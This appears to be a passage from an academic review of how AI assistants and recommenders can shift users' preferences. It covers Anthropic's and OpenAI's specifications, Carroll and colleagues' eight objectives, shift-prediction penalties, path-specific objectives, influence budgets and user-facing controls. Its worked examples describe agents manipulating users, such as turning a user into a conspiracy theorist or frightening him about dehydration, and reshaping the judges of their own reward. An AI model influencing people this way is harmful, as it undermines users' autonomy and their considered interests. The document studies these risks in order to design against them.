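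*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources.

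This comes close to making considered interests the standard, but the passage doesn't specify when the person reflects, what they have to know, or whether an endorsement counts if Claude helped to bring it about. Claude is meant to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life. Askell and colleagues give flattery and fostering isolation as examples of harmful behaviour, and moralising as an example of disrespect. These examples are useful within a conversation, but less so for small influences that add up over a year.

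Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. This would give outsiders a firmer basis for criticism, but it would not determine whether the app should follow the nurse's Sunday instruction or her verdict the next morning.

OpenAI sets out its intentions in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" allows for time that is well spent, but the commitment gives no test for which time is beneficial. The company also says it wants its models to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. This limits paternalism by giving more weight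 to what users say than to a model's opinion of what is good for them. But because the chain ranks instructions by who gave them, it doesn't help when two of the nurse's instructions conflict.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The new version also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to infer what a user intends and prefers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

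The circularity problem is more pressing when an assistant uses its memories of a user as evidence of her interests, because the assistant may have shaped the preferences it recorded. Suppose someone has talked to an assistant every evening for a year and now says she prefers it to her friends. Her memory file will record that preference accurately, but judging her considered interests also requires knowing what she wanted before the first conversation and whether she would still say the same after a month without the assistant.

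## Objectives for an agent that can change its user

An assistant with a complete record of what its user had wanted over the past year would still need a rule for combining those wishes. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's objective was her future satisfaction, it may have spent the time in between soothing her worries about her health, so that she now eats badly without guilt and is satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

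### Eight rules for scoring a plan

The paper compares eight objectives that designers could give such an agent. They differ mainly in which version of the user scores each step of the agent's plan. In the table, Bob is the user an agent can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Derek is the user who wants to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. "Unanimous improvement" is a plainer name for the rule Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD.

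| Objective | What the agent maximises | Why it appeals | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score of each step by the user's values at that step | The person living through a moment seems the right judge of it | Converting Bob pays off within three steps |
| Final reward | The score of every step by the values the user ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Converting Bob pays off in a single step, because the converted Bob is the only judge |
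| Initial reward | The score of every step by the values the user starts with | The agent can't raise its score by changing the judge | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one |
| Natural-shift reward | The score of each step by the values the user would have held by then without the agent | It allows for ordinary growth | Derek would have kept his ambition, so the agent pushes him into poetry |
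| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave the user's values on the inaction baseline | It rules out influence altogether | A therapy chatbot can't help an anxious man to want company |
| Short-sighted reward | The score of the next step alone, by the user's present values | An agent that ignores the future can't invest in changing the user | Clickbait pays off at once |
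| Privileged reward | The score of every step by one set of values that the designers consider correct | If they choose well, the agent has the right goal | Somebody has to choose, and a choice of Derek's ambition still makes him miserable |
| Unanimous improvement | A plan that every possible self scores at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such plan improves on for one self without costing another | No self does worse than it would without the agent | One objecting self is enough to block a change, however welcome it would be later |

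Recommenders that maximise engagement already use something close to real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished replies. This resembles final reward, because a reply can influence people before they judge it, for instance through flattery or a confident tone.

Optimizing for initial reward can reinforce a user's harmful preferences, although it looks safer because the agent works from a fixed record of what the user wanted. For example, if a therapy chatbot learns that record from a man who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because by then he may ask for more of that encouragement.

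Apart from the problem of clickbait, short-sighted reward is hard to use in practice because designers can't always tell whether an agent is short-sighted. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last, which also depended on the recommender's later choices. Suppose a company trains a model to predict a long-term measure, always shows the item with the highest prediction, and then retrains the model on the results. According to Carroll and colleagues, this cycle matches a standard planning method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does in the long run and improving it. With accurate enough predictions, the company would end up with the same policy as an agent that had planned for the whole period.

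The proposal to serve a user's considered interests is a form of privileged reward if designers treat those interests as one fixed set of values. Designers still face all the difficulties of finding out what the interests are.

Unanimous improvement is the paper's own proposal for permitting good influence without having to define it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An agent could persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer the chosen career. But all three selves, the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor, think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may push for either career. Because the rule never adds one self's scores to another's, it doesn't need to put them on a common scale.

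Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would usually recommend doing nothing, because inaction always counts as acceptable. Inaction does always meet the rule's first condition, but it fails the second whenever another plan suits every self better, as in Taylor's case. Such cases may be rare. Every self that the agent could bring about has a veto, so an agent with more ways of changing someone is likely to face more vetoes.

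### Frightening Charlie into drinking more water

In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him aim for three by frightening him about dehydration. He will then drink the two units he originally wanted, but he will constantly worry about dehydration.

Charlie originally values a day with one unit of water at −1 and a day with two at 0. Once he is anxious, he values a day with two units at −5. Over ten days after the change has taken hold, frightening him scores 0 under initial reward, and leaving him alone scores −10. Frightening him scores −50 under real-time reward, because he is anxious when he judges those days.

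The next table gives the agent's best plan in three of the paper's examples, assuming Bob starts with his natural values.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Frighten him |
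| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Frighten him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Unanimous improvement | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Frighten him |

An agent that optimizes real-time reward serves Derek and Charlie well but ruins Bob, while one that optimizes initial reward protects Bob but fails the other two. An agent that optimizes constrained real-time reward does nothing, so it harms nobody in the table.

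The last entry is odd because unanimous improvement is meant to be the cautious rule. Every possible version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so they all approve of the plan that makes him anxious. His original self gives no weight to anxiety he doesn't yet feel, and his anxious self would be anxious either way, so neither takes the change from calm to anxious into account. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, but it suggests the rule can permit unwanted influence as well as block good influence.

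### What the comparison establishes

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too risk-averse, which they think suggests that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers will have to either let the agent act only where the benefit is unambiguous, which favours inaction, or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

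This doesn't prove that no good objective exists. The paper tests eight rules, all of which judge a plan by adding up scores for its steps. A rule could also take into account how the agent brought a change about, for example whether the user had asked for it. The examples are also tiny. One counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The paper acknowledges that its judgments about which outcomes are desirable are its authors' own, so a reader who thinks Derek should have been a poet would fill in the table differently.

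The paper understates the difficulty by assuming that the agent knows all of a user's possible values and what would lead from one to another. A real agent would have to estimate both. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled which version of a person's values should count.

### Predicting a shift before release

A company that can't say which changes are good might still be able to predict the changes its recommender would cause and avoid the largest ones. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues set out a method for doing this in five steps:

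1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked.
2. Train a model to estimate a person's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule that connects them to choices. In the paper's rule, the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to the person. Training adjusts the estimates until the rule reproduces the choices people really made.
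3. Let the new recommender offer a list to a simulated user, predict what that user would pick, add both to the history, and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust.
5. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

The paper uses two safe shifts: no change at all, and the change that random recommendations would cause. The second is a rough substitute for how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and take in everything on offer, but it does remove the recommender's own choices.

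The penalty scores each recommended item against three sets of preferences: the user's at that moment, the user's at the start, and those the user would have had after random recommendations. A recommender that turns comedy fans into crime fans does well on the first score and badly on the other two. The retrained recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences after random lists | Total |
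|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the most engaged users, but they were engaged by things their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty brought its users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but few companies would willingly accept. The rise in the total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise it.

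These results came from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on its learned model of users instead, so the researchers tested that too. The penalised recommender still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17 and so missed much of the harm.

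The experiment used only simulated users. Their tastes changed according to a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. The researchers designed the simulation so that some tastes made users more predictable, which meant the recommender could gain from changing users' tastes. Real people also change their minds because of what they learn about the world, and predicting that might take far more data. A company could check the predictions of the recommender's model about what real users pick, but not the preferences that the model infers.

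Ashton and Franklin object that treating random recommendations as a safe shift ignores what users want to become. Another problem is that a random feed reflects whatever the site has most of. If three quarters of the videos are celebrity gossip, the method would treat a growing taste for gossip as natural and penalise a recommender that led people away from it.

### Removing the reward for influence

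In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that designers leave the user's preferences out of the agent's calculations. They call something "delicate" if it's hard to say what we want for it and easy for an agent to do harm by trying to control it, as with a person's political beliefs. Designers would remove the agent's reason to influence those beliefs, rather than reward it for producing the right ones.

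An action can increase reward along several causal paths. A good recommendation gets a click because the user already likes the topic, and it may also strengthen that taste, which leads to more clicks later. A path-specific objective counts the first effect but not the second. To do this, the agent calculates the reward each action would get if the user's preferences developed as they would under some default action.

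Suppose showing someone crime series would raise their chance of clicking on the next one from 50% to 80%. An ordinary long-term agent counts the extra 30 points as a benefit. An agent with a path-specific objective that uses the user's starting preferences as the default keeps predicting a 50% chance of a click, so it gains nothing from the change.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay there whatever it does, so pushing has no benefit in its plan and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It responds to changes in the world without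 trying to cause them, much as a recommender should adapt to a user who takes up opera for their own reasons.

Path-specific training removes the agent's incentive to change the user, but the agent may still do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested this training on a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' interests and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the drift continued. Some drift occurred even with random recommendations. Any recommender that predicts interests well will more often show people topics that already interest them, and in this simulation seeing a topic is enough to increase interest in it.

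A remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues did worse in the same test. It keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, so that no recommender benefits from the changes it causes. The moves slowed the drift in users' interests at first, but they eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the interests then drifted further than they had without the remedy.

For this reason, the method is safe only where the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions. But they also describe how stability could fail if the content that most interests someone, given their present views, would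 also radicalise them. An agent that optimises only for present interest would show it to them anyway.

Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. But real loyalty can also be a habit the user would rather not have, and a company that protected only interests would let its recommender build such a habit. Experiments can't generally measure path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how users change.

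### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that an agent will influence its users and propose to limit how much. They compare the user's preferences under the agent's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. If θₜ stands for the user's preferences at step t, the gap between the two is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E is an average over the ways things might turn out and d is some measure of distance. The agent may use only policies that satisfy two limits:

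Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the cumulative budget, and δ_max is a limit at each step.

Suppose a user's taste for sport would stay at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline, but an agent raises it by 0.02 a week for ten weeks, to 0.7. The weekly gaps of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.20 add up to 1.1. If the taste then stays at 0.7, each further week adds 0.2 to the total, even though the agent has stopped influencing it. A lasting change therefore keeps using up the budget, so a value of B that is strict over ten years would be lax over ten weeks.

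(Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the size of the gap. With δ_max at 0.2, the agent could raise the taste to 0.7 in a single week and could never take it further, however slowly it went. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.)

Using averages also leaves a loophole. If an agent is equally likely to move a moderate user's politics far to the left or far to the right, the average stays in the middle and the agent uses none of its budget. Designers could close the loophole by comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

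The hardest choice is the baseline for measuring change in the user. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. The choice can determine which apps are acceptable. Suppose an app teaches a pupil to love Bach. This uses up the budget if the baseline is no lessons, but uses little of it if the baseline is a good music teacher. With the teacher as the baseline, an app that taught her nothing would go over budget.

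Kanwal and Tran also recognise that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their lives are already going badly, as with addiction. A budget limits how much a person changes but not in which direction, so they combine it with the requirements described earlier, such as inner coherence. They leave others to choose the values of B and δ_max, the measure of distance and the baseline.

### Leaving control with the user

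A company can avoid some of these judgments by letting users make them. Lanier wanted people to be able to see and change what an agent assumed about them, and Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature now offers a version of this. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Meta also uses on Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the system checks each one against what the person has done. It then displays some of them in plain words, such as "Painting". Users can add or remove interests, and later inferences can't override their edits.

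In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested, and 29% were passing interests. These are the mistakes one would expect from an agent that learns from clicks, and a readable profile lets people correct them.

Users' edits to their interests also change which videos they receive. On the day people declared new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. In a randomised test, switching off the parts of the system that act on declared interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest seems harder. An extra filter reduced the same-day reappearance of unwanted interests by only 11.8%.

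People liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on each matching video. This comparison was not randomised, and the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways. If the pattern holds, a company that maximised viewing time would have a reason to give people less of what they ask for.

A visible profile works best when the agent has misjudged the user, and less well when the agent has changed her. The user in the earlier example who came to click on 62% of videos about topic A would find "topic A" in her profile and correctly mark it as accurate. To notice the change, she would need to see her profile from a year ago.

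People also have to use the controls. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes steering a feed with requests in ordinary language, cites research showing that people rarely use existing controls and still feel they have little say. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) interviewed 19 people, 12 of whom felt they had limited control over recommenders. Those who had opened the settings found only basic options. Participants felt more in control when an action produced an immediate, visible change, which suggests that some people ignore controls because they have seen no effect from using them. *SteerEval* (2026) adds that steering should take little effort and that users need to understand how to do it.

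According to *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), there is solid evidence that control makes users more satisfied, even when it makes recommendations less accurate. But better controls would help only people who know what they want to change, and a user may feel that something is off without knowing which setting would fix it. A profile in plain words can also reveal sensitive preferences, as *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) points out.

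A reset lets users discard the agent's model without identifying what is wrong with it. Some participants in the interview study wanted something similar, such as a way to bypass their past preferences or a feed that was "3/4 familiar, 1/4 different". If the father at the golf course stopped going there, a reset would end his golf holiday recommendations for good. It would do less for the user who now prefers topic A, because her first few clicks would teach the agent the same preference again. She would need a period of more varied recommendations, and perhaps some time away from the feed.

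Asking the user before a lasting change, as Ashton and Franklin propose, is the only one of these measures that deals with influence before it happens. They have not tested whether people would answer such questions or read them carefully. Asking in advance also depends on the kind of prediction that Carroll and colleagues attempted in 2022. Most influence comes in small amounts. A feed that shows someone 200 videos a day can't ask about each one, and no single video may matter enough to justify a question. The feed could instead ask about the trend every few months. For instance, it could tell a viewer that crime videos have gone from a tenth to half of what she watches, and ask whether she wants that share to keep growing, stay the same or shrink.
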